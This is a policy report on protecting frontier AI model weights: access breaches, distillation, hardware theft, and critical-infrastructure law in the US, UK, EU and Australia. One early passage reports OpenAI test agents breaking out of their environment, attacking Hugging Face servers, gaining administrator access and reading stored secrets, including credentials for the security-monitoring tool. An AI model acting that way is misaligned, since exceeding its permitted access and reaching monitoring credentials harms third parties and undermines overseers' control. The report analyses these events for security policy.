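On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company offered it to only about 40 organisations. A handful of people in a private online forum were using it the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), and they still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks later. Bloomberg's evidence came from an anonymous source, documents and a live demonstration by the group. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds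 that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group used information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training company.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web reported that the company had no evidence that the access had affected its own systems. Controls on who could log in through an outside company failed, and whoever was monitoring the model's use did not notice the unauthorized group for two weeks.

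Nothing suggests that the group obtained the weights, although some headlines used the word "leaked". The group could put questions to Mythos on Anthropic's machines, and a developer can stop that by closing the account. Meta was in a much worse position in 2023, when the weights file was out. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, a corporate security chief, who reasoned that if a random forum had got in, then "it's already been breached by China." He may be right, but he offered no evidence. He also argued, more convincingly, that thousands of people at the 40 organisations probably had access, so a leak was close to inevitable.

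In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents, working on a test of hacking skills, broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face to complete the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitors the company's security. In a separate test that day, another model used material the earlier agents had left behind to give itself administrator rights. Axios does not list model weights among the things the agents reached. Even so, this is the deepest publicly documented intrusion into a frontier developer's infrastructure, and the company has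 confirmed it.

OpenAI had warnings before the worst of the incident. About seven weeks earlier, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, an automated alert led on-call staff to suspicious activity, but they decided not to stop the test. More sensors would not have fixed that failure, because the alert worked. The isolation of the test environment also failed. The draft SL5 standard has yet to address this risk, and these agents were acting only to finish an assigned test.

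### Distillation is not theft of weights

In testimony to the US Senate in April 2026, the AI policy researcher Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report on three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The companies used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that Anthropic judged to be attempts at distillation, or training one model on another's answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which is normal for a busy customer.

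In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distillation. Their joint advisory describes campaigns to extract capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet. The advisory doesn't establish that any of the companies has a copy of another developer's weights.

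Writers on the subject often blur the distinction between stealing a model's weights and collecting its answers. Just Security, for example, recounts that in 2024 Microsoft's researchers saw people with alleged ties to DeepSeek "exfiltrating large volumes of data" through OpenAI's public interface. That interface returns the model's answers and doesn't expose its weights, though the wording makes the incident sound like a break-in.

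A company that distils a model gets an imitation of its behaviour. The company still needs its own model good enough to learn from the answers, and has to pay for the training. It can copy only what the developer lets customers use, so it can't copy an unreleased model. A thief who steals the weights gets the exact model immediately, even if it hasn't been released.

Distillation also calls for different defences from weight theft. American developers have invested heavily in insider-threat programmes and cybersecurity to protect their weights, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation bypasses these defences. Limiting outgoing data would not help much either. If each of Anthropic's 16 million suspect exchanges returned 5,000 bytes of text, the total would be 80 gigabytes, about a twentieth of the Kimi K3 download, spread across thousands of accounts over a long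 period. The useful measures are checks on who the customers are and what they ask for.

Distillation is therefore a poor argument for putting fences and guards around data centres. It also makes them less useful, because a rival that can use paid access to a model to train a fair imitation has less need to steal the original. The exception is an unreleased model, which a rival can get only by theft.

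### Stolen hardware and drone strikes

Thieves have stolen a great deal of AI equipment in 2026, nearly all of it from lorries. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an NBC investigation that found about two dozen such thefts in the United States since 2025, with losses of more than $100 million since June. One load bound for a site in Georgia was worth $13 million, and a single server rack bound for Texas was worth $10 million.

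Other estimates are higher. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, gives a headline figure of $150 million. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* puts the losses at "hundreds of millions" and says some of the hardware goes to China. The estimates probably cover different periods, and none is an official statistic. Police do publish individual cases, however. Fortune (2026) cites a Nevada police department's news release about a shipment worth about $15 million.

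The thieves seem to be choosing their targets more carefully. Cargo thefts of all kinds fell by 26% over a year while the value of the stolen goods more than doubled, according to figures from the tracking firm CargoNet quoted by TechSpot. In one case in April, thieves took 34,560 optical cables and 96 network switch modules that were being shipped from Mississippi to Texas.

These thefts show how poorly protected the hardware is before it reaches a guarded site. They are not evidence that anyone is trying to steal models, because a server on its way to a building site has no weights on it and the motive appears to be resale. RAND's nine categories of attack include the supply chain, but a security rule that applied only inside the data centre's fence would not cover hardware in transit.

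Military attacks have also reached data centres. In March 2026, during the US-Israeli war with Iran, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage disrupted cloud services across the region. Amazon did not report any loss of secrets.

The strikes provide the strongest argument so far for treating data centres as critical infrastructure in the ordinary sense of something a country needs to keep running. They also fit the nuclear rule that leaves foreign enemies to the government, since nobody expects a cloud company to run its own air defences. The danger to weights is more indirect. Amazon urged customers in the region to move their work elsewhere, and an AI developer in that position would have to copy its models to other sites with little time to check where the copies end up.

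### What developers have not disclosed

Each of these cases became public because a leaker posted the file, prosecutors brought charges, a journalist found a source, or a company published its own report. A state that copied a model and kept quiet would trigger none of these disclosures.

Companies also have a good deal of choice about what they disclose. After the Hugging Face attack, the Californian broadcaster KQED noted that no rule requires AI developers to tell the public when a model escapes its controls, whereas hacked companies in California must disclose data breaches. Legal duties to report incidents to the government are separate. KQED added that silence from other developers, including Meta, did not mean that nothing had happened to them. By late August, Axios was reporting that Meta, too, had disclosed that one of its models had hacked real systems during testing.

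Members of Congress have written to AI developers about their security. An April 2026 letter published by Senator Banks's office (2026) included questions about whether developers believed they could robustly secure their weights and how they vetted and monitored staff with privileged access. In August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents. Both companies replied, but neither provided the logs the members wanted. Anthropic did not say how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment, or which internal systems such a model could reach, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), published by Casar's office.

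In the autumn, Representative Ro Khanna wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI asking for all their data on known attempts by hostile actors to obtain model weights, and for details of their current defences. The Chinese financial news site CFi.CN (2026) reported the letter on 1 October, including Khanna's argument that national security and the economy had never depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a few companies. The site also described direct theft of complete weights as still relatively rare, but named no cases. None of the five companies appears to have published a reply.

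Khanna was right to ask about attempts as well as successes. If a developer has lost no weights in three years, its defences may be excellent, or nobody capable may have tried, or someone may have succeeded without being noticed. Those explanations would require very different rules, and the public cases don't show which is right. A count of serious attempts, with how far each one got and who noticed it, would help distinguish the first two. The third is harder to rule out, because a developer can report only the intrusions it has found. The State Department detected the Microsoft hackers because it had its own logs, and outsiders have nothing like that for model weights.

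## What critical infrastructure designation does in the United States

In 2026 several American groups proposed that the federal government designate AI, or the data centres that run it, as critical infrastructure. Such a designation is a government's formal decision that a sector or facility is essential. In the United States it mostly brings meetings, warnings and offers of help. Binding security rules come from separate laws, which Congress has passed for only some sectors. The designation also covers nuclear plants and power grids, but it would not by itself give a data centre a nuclear plant's guards and inspectors.

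### Choosing the sectors

Congress put the legal definition of critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001. It covers systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the idea to military theorists between the world wars, who thought that bombing an enemy's industry might win a war without heavy losses.

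The president decides which sectors count as critical infrastructure. President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), signed in April 2024, replaced a 2013 directive from President Obama and kept its 16 sectors. They include energy, nuclear, chemicals, water, health care, communications and information technology (IT). Neither AI nor data centres have their own sector.

Identifying individual sites has been harder. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 160 key assets in its database in 2003 and 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. Congress tightened the process in 2007, and by May 2021 a much stricter list had 1,404 entries, 88 of them in the top tier. But officials and companies told government auditors that this list was of little use, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under NSM-22, CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, began another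 list, of "systemically important entities".

### What a designated sector gets

Each sector has a sector risk management agency, the federal body that works with it on security. The Department of Energy is responsible for the energy sector, for example, and CISA is responsible for eight sectors and coordinates the whole system. These agencies study their sectors' risks, write plans and meet with companies.

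Sources disagree about how much power this gives them. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report, says they have authority to set minimum security requirements, whereas the Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls them "non-regulatory". The second description is closer, because a president can tell agencies how to use their existing powers, but only Congress can give them new ones over private companies. Some of these agencies do regulate their sectors, but under other laws. The Biden administration conceded in NSM-22 that voluntary approaches had not achieved enough and that mandatory minimum requirements were necessary.

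For nearly two decades, companies and officials discussed threats in private councils under a framework called the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Trump administration abolished it in March 2025. Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reported that some industries then stopped discussing certain sensitive subjects with the government.

DHS announced a replacement on 1 July 2026, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CISA runs it and approves the members. It has councils for single sectors, problems that cross sectors, industries that span several sectors, and regions. Its two-year term is renewable. According to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*, ANCHOR-CI meetings are exempt from the federal law that opens advisory committees to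 the public, so companies can discuss weaknesses without disclosing them publicly.

However, the new framework lacks CIPAC's liability protections, the part of the old framework that industry valued most. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that these protections had let executives discuss incidents without fear of antitrust or regulatory trouble. Their absence would matter to AI developers, who compete directly and would be describing their security failures in front of the government.

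Two other laws protect companies that share information. A 2002 law exempts security information that companies voluntarily give DHS from public-records releases and limits its use in civil lawsuits. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack. The 2015 law applies to private companies generally, so an AI developer can use it without being designated critical infrastructure.

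The 2015 law may not last, though. It lapsed in September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it for short periods. The latest renewal expires on 11 December 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want an extension through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

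Designation can also give companies access to federal services, often for free. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) lists help with incidents and continuity planning, security software, and real-time threat intelligence. Security software would help a small water company more than it would help Google. A frontier developer could find the threat intelligence much more useful than the software, because it has no other way to learn what US intelligence agencies know about the targets of foreign intelligence services.

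How much help is available depends on the state of CISA. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is rebuilding after staffing cuts and reviewing its services over the next year. The Trump administration also wants state and local governments to take on more of the work. An executive order of March 2025 called for new federal policies to bring this about, but the Congressional Research Service could find none a year later, and the American Security Project was still treating NSM-22 as the governing framework in June 2026. Moving work to the states may suit floods and storms, but it suits model weights badly because a state emergency office has little to offer against a foreign intelligence service.

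### Where binding rules come from

In sectors with strict security rules, a separate statute authorizes the rules, and the body that writes them is often not the sector risk management agency.

| Sector | Sector risk management agency | Who sets binding security rules | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Department of Energy | NERC, with federal approval | Energy Policy Act of 2005 |
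| Nuclear power | DHS | NRC | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 |
| Chemicals | DHS | DHS, through CFATS, until July 2023 | Temporary authority, first passed in 2006 |
| Information technology | DHS | No sector-wide security regulator | None |

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a non-profit body that writes standards for the high-voltage grid. These standards were largely voluntary until a blackout in 2003 cut power to about 50 million people. Congress then provided for binding standards, which take effect once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them. A power company sorts its control systems by how badly their failure or misuse could affect the grid, then applies stricter controls to the more important ones. The standards cover networks, staff access, physical security, suppliers and recovery, and companies that violate them can be fined.

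NERC also assesses threats to the grid as a whole, and in January 2026 it rated the insider threat highest, at 3.75 for likelihood and 4.67 for impact. The American Security Project points out that nobody produces an equivalent rating for AI data centres. NERC's standards protect the grid and not a customer's files, even when the customer is a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

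Nuclear rules are stricter because nobody may operate a reactor without a licence from the NRC. An applicant has to submit plans for physical security, guard training, emergencies and computer security, and must follow them once it has the licence. If it doesn't, the NRC can fine it or order it to shut down, and these powers let the NRC enforce the design-basis threat. No federal statute requires a licence to train or store a frontier model, so designation would not give a regulator a comparable licence to withhold.

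The chemical industry is the best test of what designation does by itself. Under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a site that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 dangerous chemicals had to report it to DHS. DHS then decided whether the site was high-risk and, if so, put it in one of four tiers. High-risk sites had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, which specified results and let the company choose how to achieve them. Inspectors checked the plan against the site. The programme covered theft as well as sabotage and toxic releases, since some chemicals can be used to make bombs.

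A designated sector can lose its main federal security programme without losing its designation, as the chemical sector did in July 2023. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) programme covered more than 3,000 high-risk sites, but it had always depended on temporary authority, which expired after Senator Paul blocked a quick vote to renew it. The sector kept the same lead agency and voluntary advice, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could no longer inspect sites, enforce their security plans or require them to report their chemicals.

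### Incident reporting under CIRCIA

One legal duty follows the sector list fairly closely. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in the 16 sectors to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. The duty starts only when CISA finishes the detailed rule, which it proposed in April 2024 and had not finished by late September 2026. In *US*, a feature on the coming requirements, Poireault (2026) wrote that the measure should move forward soon but that key details remained uncertain.

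CISA's 2024 draft rule for CIRCIA covers any company in an existing critical infrastructure sector that is too large to count as a small business, plus some smaller ones. The big cloud providers plainly belong to the IT sector, and frontier developers very probably do too. Unless the final rule is much narrower, they will have to report cyber incidents whether or not AI becomes a sector, although advocates of designation often present CIRCIA coverage as one of its benefits.

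For weights, CIRCIA is more useful than the definition of critical infrastructure because it counts a substantial loss of confidentiality as an incident, which would presumably include a hacker's theft of a frontier model. But the 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a theft that nobody notices never has to be reported. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests, so the public might not learn more about attacks on developers, even though the government would.

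### The proposals of 2026

*The Invisible Backbone*, published in August by the non-profit advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is the broader of the two main proposals. It calls for the president to create an AI sector by memorandum, covering models and their weights, data centres, specialised chips and the services that deliver AI to customers. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, told Johnson that CISA was the natural lead agency. The group also wants intelligence agencies to assess risks to the sector and share what they can with companies.

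Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its case on CISA's four tests for new sectors. A candidate sector must perform a common function, its disruption must be debilitating, existing frameworks must fail to manage its risks, and closer coordination must be likely to benefit it. Two earlier candidates, space and the bioeconomy, did not become sectors in 2024. Officials said that space was already part of many sectors and that the bioeconomy's risks were not distinctive enough.

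Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI has no adequate regulator and faces unique threats, including the theft of weights. This reasonably answers the objection about the bioeconomy, but it works less well against the objection about space, because the group's own report describes how AI is spreading through government, finance, energy and IT.

The American Security Project's narrower proposal, from June, would make AI data centres the 17th sector, with CISA in charge. It focuses mainly on "continuity of compute", or keeping the machines running, and recommends spare capacity at distant sites. It would cover data centres that meet the threshold in a 2025 executive order on permits, which for AI sites is more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. That threshold is a reasonable way to find the sites whose failure would cause the most disruption, but a poor way to find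 weights, because a storage room that uses very little power can hold a complete copy of a frontier model.

In 2026 a House subcommittee heard testimony on whether AI data centres should be a critical infrastructure sector. According to ClearanceJobs, the subcommittee's chairman, Andy Ogles, complained that the current framework "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for understanding the risk or leading the response when, for example, a data centre is attacked, disrupted or taken offline.

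The Trump administration does not appear to have taken a public position. CISA's strategic plan, published in October, mentions AI only briefly, according to *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (Geller, 2026). On 26 November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems. No order adding AI or data centres to the 16 sectors seems to have followed by early December.

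### Objections and replies

Many security specialists worry that designation would be only a label. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington has a habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". He argued that a new sector would be mostly ceremonial if CISA loses capacity while data centres grow in importance. The history of CFATS and CIPAC supports him. Advocates can reply that an agency with a clear assignment is better placed to ask for money and staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation also asks Congress for enforceable standards and audits of data centres, though Congress could order both without a designation.

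Designation might also start a turf war between agencies, as Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, predicted in his interview with Johnson. Johnson notes that the Commerce and Treasury departments have been prominent under the Trump administration. Maksimov responds that CISA already has the legal mission and experience of coordinating across departments. A council exists to settle overlaps, but CISA's *Federal Senior Leadership Council Charter* (2024) describes it as "consensus-based", which presumably makes it hard to overrule a department that disagrees. CISA would need help to protect weights in any case, because much of the government's knowledge of foreign spies is at the National Security Agency and the FBI, and the government's main testers of frontier models work for Commerce.

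Another objection is that existing sectors already cover AI. Hayden expects frontier models to count as critical infrastructure one day but thinks this could happen through the IT and telecommunications sectors. John Carberry, a specialist quoted by ClearanceJobs, argues that dividing responsibility between those two sectors leaves a gap in oversight. He has a point about data centres, which depend on both. But ANCHOR-CI allows councils for industries that span several sectors, so DHS could probably set one up for AI developers and their cloud providers without waiting for the president. In April 2026 the White House told agencies to exchange information with companies about distillation, without creating a new sector.

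The most political objection is that companies and police would use the new channels to watch critics of AI. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups have spent months lobbying for designation, and cites unnamed sources who say designation would largely serve to increase surveillance of individual critics. This is thin evidence for a strong claim about motive. *The Invisible Backbone* gives foreign attacks and cascading failures as its reasons and doesn't call for surveillance of protesters.

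However, the risk exists whatever anyone's motives are. ANCHOR-CI brings companies together with law enforcement and intelligence officials in meetings closed to the public. The American Security Project includes protesters and anti-AI groups in its discussion of physical threats, citing attacks with homemade explosives. Police have good reason to warn a data centre about a bomber, but a council could drift from sharing such warnings into compiling files on people who attend planning meetings.

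The 2015 sharing law guards against this. It covers technical signs of attack and requires companies to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. Discussions of physical security in the councils fall largely outside that law, so a designation order would need its own limit. This limit would barely weaken weight security, because protecting weights requires information about intruders, suppliers and staff with access, and hardly any about people who dislike AI.

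### Theft as opposed to uptime

The phrase "incapacity or destruction" in the definition of critical infrastructure fits an outage well, but it doesn't fit the copying of model weights, because the originals still work afterward. A lawyer could argue that the theft harms national security, but the definition covers the harm that would result if the asset stopped working.

The later parts of the system have the same emphasis. According to CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, systemically important entities are identified by the harm that their "disruption or malfunction" would cause. DHS has ranked individual assets by deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and effects on national security. A stolen model would probably score only on national security at first. Much infrastructure policy also tries to make each asset less critical by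 having others ready to take over, which for model weights means more copies to guard.

An AI sector could still help protect weights. It might give developers earlier warnings of theft attempts by foreign intelligence services, and a known agency to call when they suspect an intrusion. A council that included cloud providers and landlords could work on the divided control of rented sites, provided the sector covered all of them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's definition is broad enough for this and names weights. The American Security Project's definition centres on buildings and would fit less well.

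Designation would not require a developer to withstand a particular attacker, limit who can copy a checkpoint, or admit inspectors. Congress would have to pass a law closer to CFATS to create those duties. That law would have to name theft of weights as a risk, and it could not use the size of a site's electricity bill to decide which sites it covers.

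## Data centres as critical infrastructure in Britain, the European Union and Australia

The European Union and Australia already have laws that put binding security duties on some data centres, and Britain is close to passing one. To compare these laws, suppose a landlord owns a 200-megawatt building and provides its power, cooling and guards. A frontier developer rents all of it, installs its own computers and trains a model there. An intruder then gets into the developer's network and copies the latest checkpoint without damaging anything or interrupting the training run.

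This hypothetical site would be very large by British standards. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts the country's total data centre capacity at about 2 gigawatts, so the site would equal about a tenth of it.

### Britain's one-megawatt threshold

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. As in the United States, the designation brought no binding rules. The government's policy paper *Data centres*, updated in March 2026, acknowledges that there were still no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience.

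The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add data centres to the cyber rules that Britain has applied to energy, water and transport since 2018. It had not become law by 5 December 2026. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the Bill passes, the data centre duties will start only when ministers make further regulations.

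The Bill defines a data centre service as the provision of a physical structure that houses IT equipment, along with the power, cooling, security and other systems that support it. Two size thresholds apply, both based on the most power available to the IT equipment:

- 1 megawatt for a site that serves other organisations
- 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" site, whose sole purpose is to provide IT services to the business that owns or manages it

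The landlord of the hypothetical site exceeds its threshold 200 times over. The developer isn't an operator of a data centre service, because it doesn't provide the building. If it bought the building and ran it for its own use, it would have the same duties as the landlord. A developer can therefore stay outside this part of the regime by renting, although the weights and the people who might steal them are the same either way.

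The one-megawatt threshold is far lower than the 100 megawatts in the American Security Project's proposal, and one megawatt would run only about eight of the densest AI racks sold in 2025. A storage room could still fall below it. Baroness Kidron's amendment, published in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would let the regulator bring a data centre of any size under the rules if an incident there would be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. The regulator could use this power for a small site that hospitals depend on, but less easily for a storage room whose failure nobody outside the company would notice.

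The Bill as introduced made the technology secretary and Ofcom, the communications regulator, jointly responsible for data centres. The government has since chosen Ofcom as the operational regulator. Ofcom will be able to demand information, interview staff and enter premises. Operators will have three months to register and must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems their service relies on.

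Fines are currently capped at £17 million, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*. The Bill raises the cap to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for more serious breaches, and sets it at £10 million or 2% for lesser ones. It also lets ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds, with fines of up to 10% of turnover for ignoring them. This may be the Bill's most useful power for protecting weights, because a minister could act on secret intelligence and order a specific precaution. But the order could go only to a regulated company, which at the hypothetical site is the landlord.

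### What the British landlord would have to report

*The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2018) require an operator to report any incident that has a significant impact on the continuity of its service. The operator judges significance by the number of users disrupted, the duration and the area affected. A theft of model weights that does not disrupt the service therefore does not meet this test.

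The government came to think this test too narrow for ordinary cyber attacks as well. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys describes an intention to capture compromised data and spyware, which can do a lot of harm without interrupting anything. For data centres, the Bill would require a report of any incident that "could have had, has had, is having or is likely to have" one of these effects:

- a significant impact on the operation or security of the systems relied on to provide the data centre service
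- a significant impact on the continuity of that service
- any other significant impact in the United Kingdom

The operator must send Ofcom a brief notice within 24 hours of first becoming aware of the incident, and a full one within 72 hours. Copies go to the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. The operator must then tell the customers likely to have suffered from the incident.

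At the hypothetical site, the landlord's systems include door controls, cameras and cooling. The intruder used none of them, so the theft doesn't fit the first item in the list. It doesn't fit the second either, because the service continued. The third is broad enough to cover it. Losing a frontier model to a foreign state would be significant on most readings, although ministers have yet to define "significant" in regulations. The Bill's factors for other essential services include whether somebody has compromised the confidentiality of users' data, and the regulations for data centres could usefully include the same factor.

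A theft with help from inside the building would be easier to classify. If a bribed guard lets someone into the computer hall, the landlord's own security has failed, and the Bill's phrase "could have had" means the landlord might have to report the incident even if the intruder took nothing. Baroness Neville-Jones proposed deleting those three words. Her case is reasonable, because nearly any fault could have had a significant impact if enough other things had gone wrong, and Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, already expects the Bill to increase the number of reportable incidents. But the deletion would remove the duty to report many of the attempted thefts that a government worried about weights would most want to know about.

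### The developer's position in Britain

The developer might also come under the Bill as a provider of "relevant digital services", which are online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. A company that sells access to its model over the internet looks a little like a cloud provider, but the definition requires a flexible pool of computing resources that customers can share, and it excludes computing that a company provides solely for its own business. That exclusion clearly covers training a model in-house. Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the list, mainly to make the government say whether chatbots were already on it.

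In October 2026 the government proposed an AI clause of its own, and accounts of it differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes it as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and further regulations to follow. On either account, the clause could in principle lead to a duty on developers to report stolen weights, but it would not create one straight away. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed mandatory incident reporting as a gap in AI regulation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

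The British government's published case for regulating data centres is mostly about outages. Its main example is from the July 2022 heatwave, when two data centres serving a London hospital trust failed and took down most clinical systems at three hospitals. This focus on continuity explains why the Bill protects buildings better than it protects tenants' secrets.

### How the European Union classifies data centres

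The EU regulates data centre providers according to company size rather than electricity supply. Its main cybersecurity directive, NIS2 (2022), lists data centre service providers under digital infrastructure and covers those with at least 50 staff, or with a turnover and balance sheet that both exceed €10 million. Large providers are "essential entities", which are supervised more closely, and member states must set the maximum fine for them at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

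The landlord of a 200-megawatt site would almost certainly be an essential entity under NIS2. The directive's preamble excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, so an AI developer that bought the building for its own use would not become a regulated data centre provider in the EU, though it would in Britain.

A second directive, on the resilience of critical entities, covers physical security, including fences, access control and background checks for people in sensitive roles, but these duties don't apply to data centres unless national law adds them. The directive's annex lists data centre providers, so a government can identify one as critical. However, Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure, banking and financial markets from the chapters containing the operator's duties, on the grounds that other EU laws already cover these sectors. NIS2 does require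 some physical protection, and a data centre that a government identifies as critical automatically becomes an essential entity under NIS2, whatever its size.

The detailed requirements for data centres are in an implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in October 2024. Several would help protect model weights. A provider must classify its assets by how much confidentiality they need, and log relevant traffic in and out of its network. It must also divide the network into segments and keep administrators' traffic separate from the rest, which would help protect the management network. The regulation also covers strong authentication, privileged accounts, removable storage, suppliers, the building's perimeter and, where feasible, background checks on staff whose roles call for them.

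This is a decent general standard, and a company that met all of it would be much better protected than RAND's hypothetical firm with SL1 security. However, it doesn't limit how much data can leave or specify what kind of attacker the provider must withstand. The duties also cover only the provider's own systems, so a provider could comply fully while a developer renting space in its data centre stored checkpoints on a badly protected server.

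Enforcement of these rules depends on national law. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write NIS2 into their own laws. In May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not reported having fully done so. Germany's law took effect only in December 2025. Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026) reports that the Irish cabinet approved publication of the necessary bill in 2026. Ireland's delay matters because NIS2 puts data centre and cloud providers under the member state where they have their main establishment, and many American technology companies run their European business from Dublin. The implementing regulation applies directly across the EU, but it fills in duties that companies owe under national law, so it has little force where that law is missing.

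### Trade secrets in the European reporting rules

Under NIS2, a provider must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. The implementing regulation spells out what counts as significant, and it is much less tied to disruption than the old British test. A data centre provider must report if:

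- the service is completely unavailable, or is limited for more than an hour
- a suspected malicious act has compromised the confidentiality, integrity or authenticity of data related to the provision of the service
- somebody has compromised physical access to the data centre

Under the regulation, an incident is also significant if it has caused, or could cause, the theft of any covered provider's trade secrets or a direct financial loss to that provider of more than €500,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower.

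The trade-secret rule is the closest thing in any of these regimes to a duty to report stolen weights, but it applies to the regulated company's own secrets. At the invented site, the landlord is the regulated company and the developer owns the secret. The landlord might have to report the theft under the second item in the list, but only if a checkpoint on a tenant's machine is "related to the provision" of a service that consists of space, power and cooling. A cautious landlord might report it even if unsure, but the wording gives others grounds not to.

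The answer changes if the developer is itself a cloud provider. NIS2's preamble counts software as a service as a form of cloud computing, so a company that sells answers from a hosted model could reasonably count as a cloud provider. If a regulator agreed, the developer would have to report the theft of its own trade secrets within 24 hours of discovering it, even if no customer noticed anything. The training cluster would probably be in scope too, because NIS2 covers the systems a company uses for its operations as well as those it uses to serve customers. The British duty on digital service providers covers only the systems they rely on to provide the service, so it might protect a model on sale but not one still in training.

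That reading is arguable, and it wouldn't cover a developer that only trains models and sells nothing. The EU also regulates frontier developers directly through its AI Act and the accompanying Code of Practice.

### Australia's test of who the customer is

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 has had a category for data storage or processing since 2021. An asset qualifies if a commercial provider knowingly uses it wholly or mainly to serve government bodies or companies responsible for other critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a bank. For those companies, the service must involve "business critical data", which includes personal information on at least 20,000 people and information needed to run the infrastructure.

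The category has no threshold in megawatts or staff, so it includes a small server hall that stores records for a state government. The invented site, with one private AI developer as its only tenant, is probably outside it, in which case neither the landlord nor the developer would have duties under the Act, including any duty to report a theft of the weights.

The home affairs minister could change that under the Act by making rules that add assets, or by privately declaring an asset critical if publicity would itself endanger national security. In both cases the asset must matter to social or economic stability, defence or national security. This test suits weights better than one based on breakdown, because it doesn't depend on whether the asset keeps working. A private declaration also names the responsible entity, so the minister might be able to choose the developer rather than the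 landlord.

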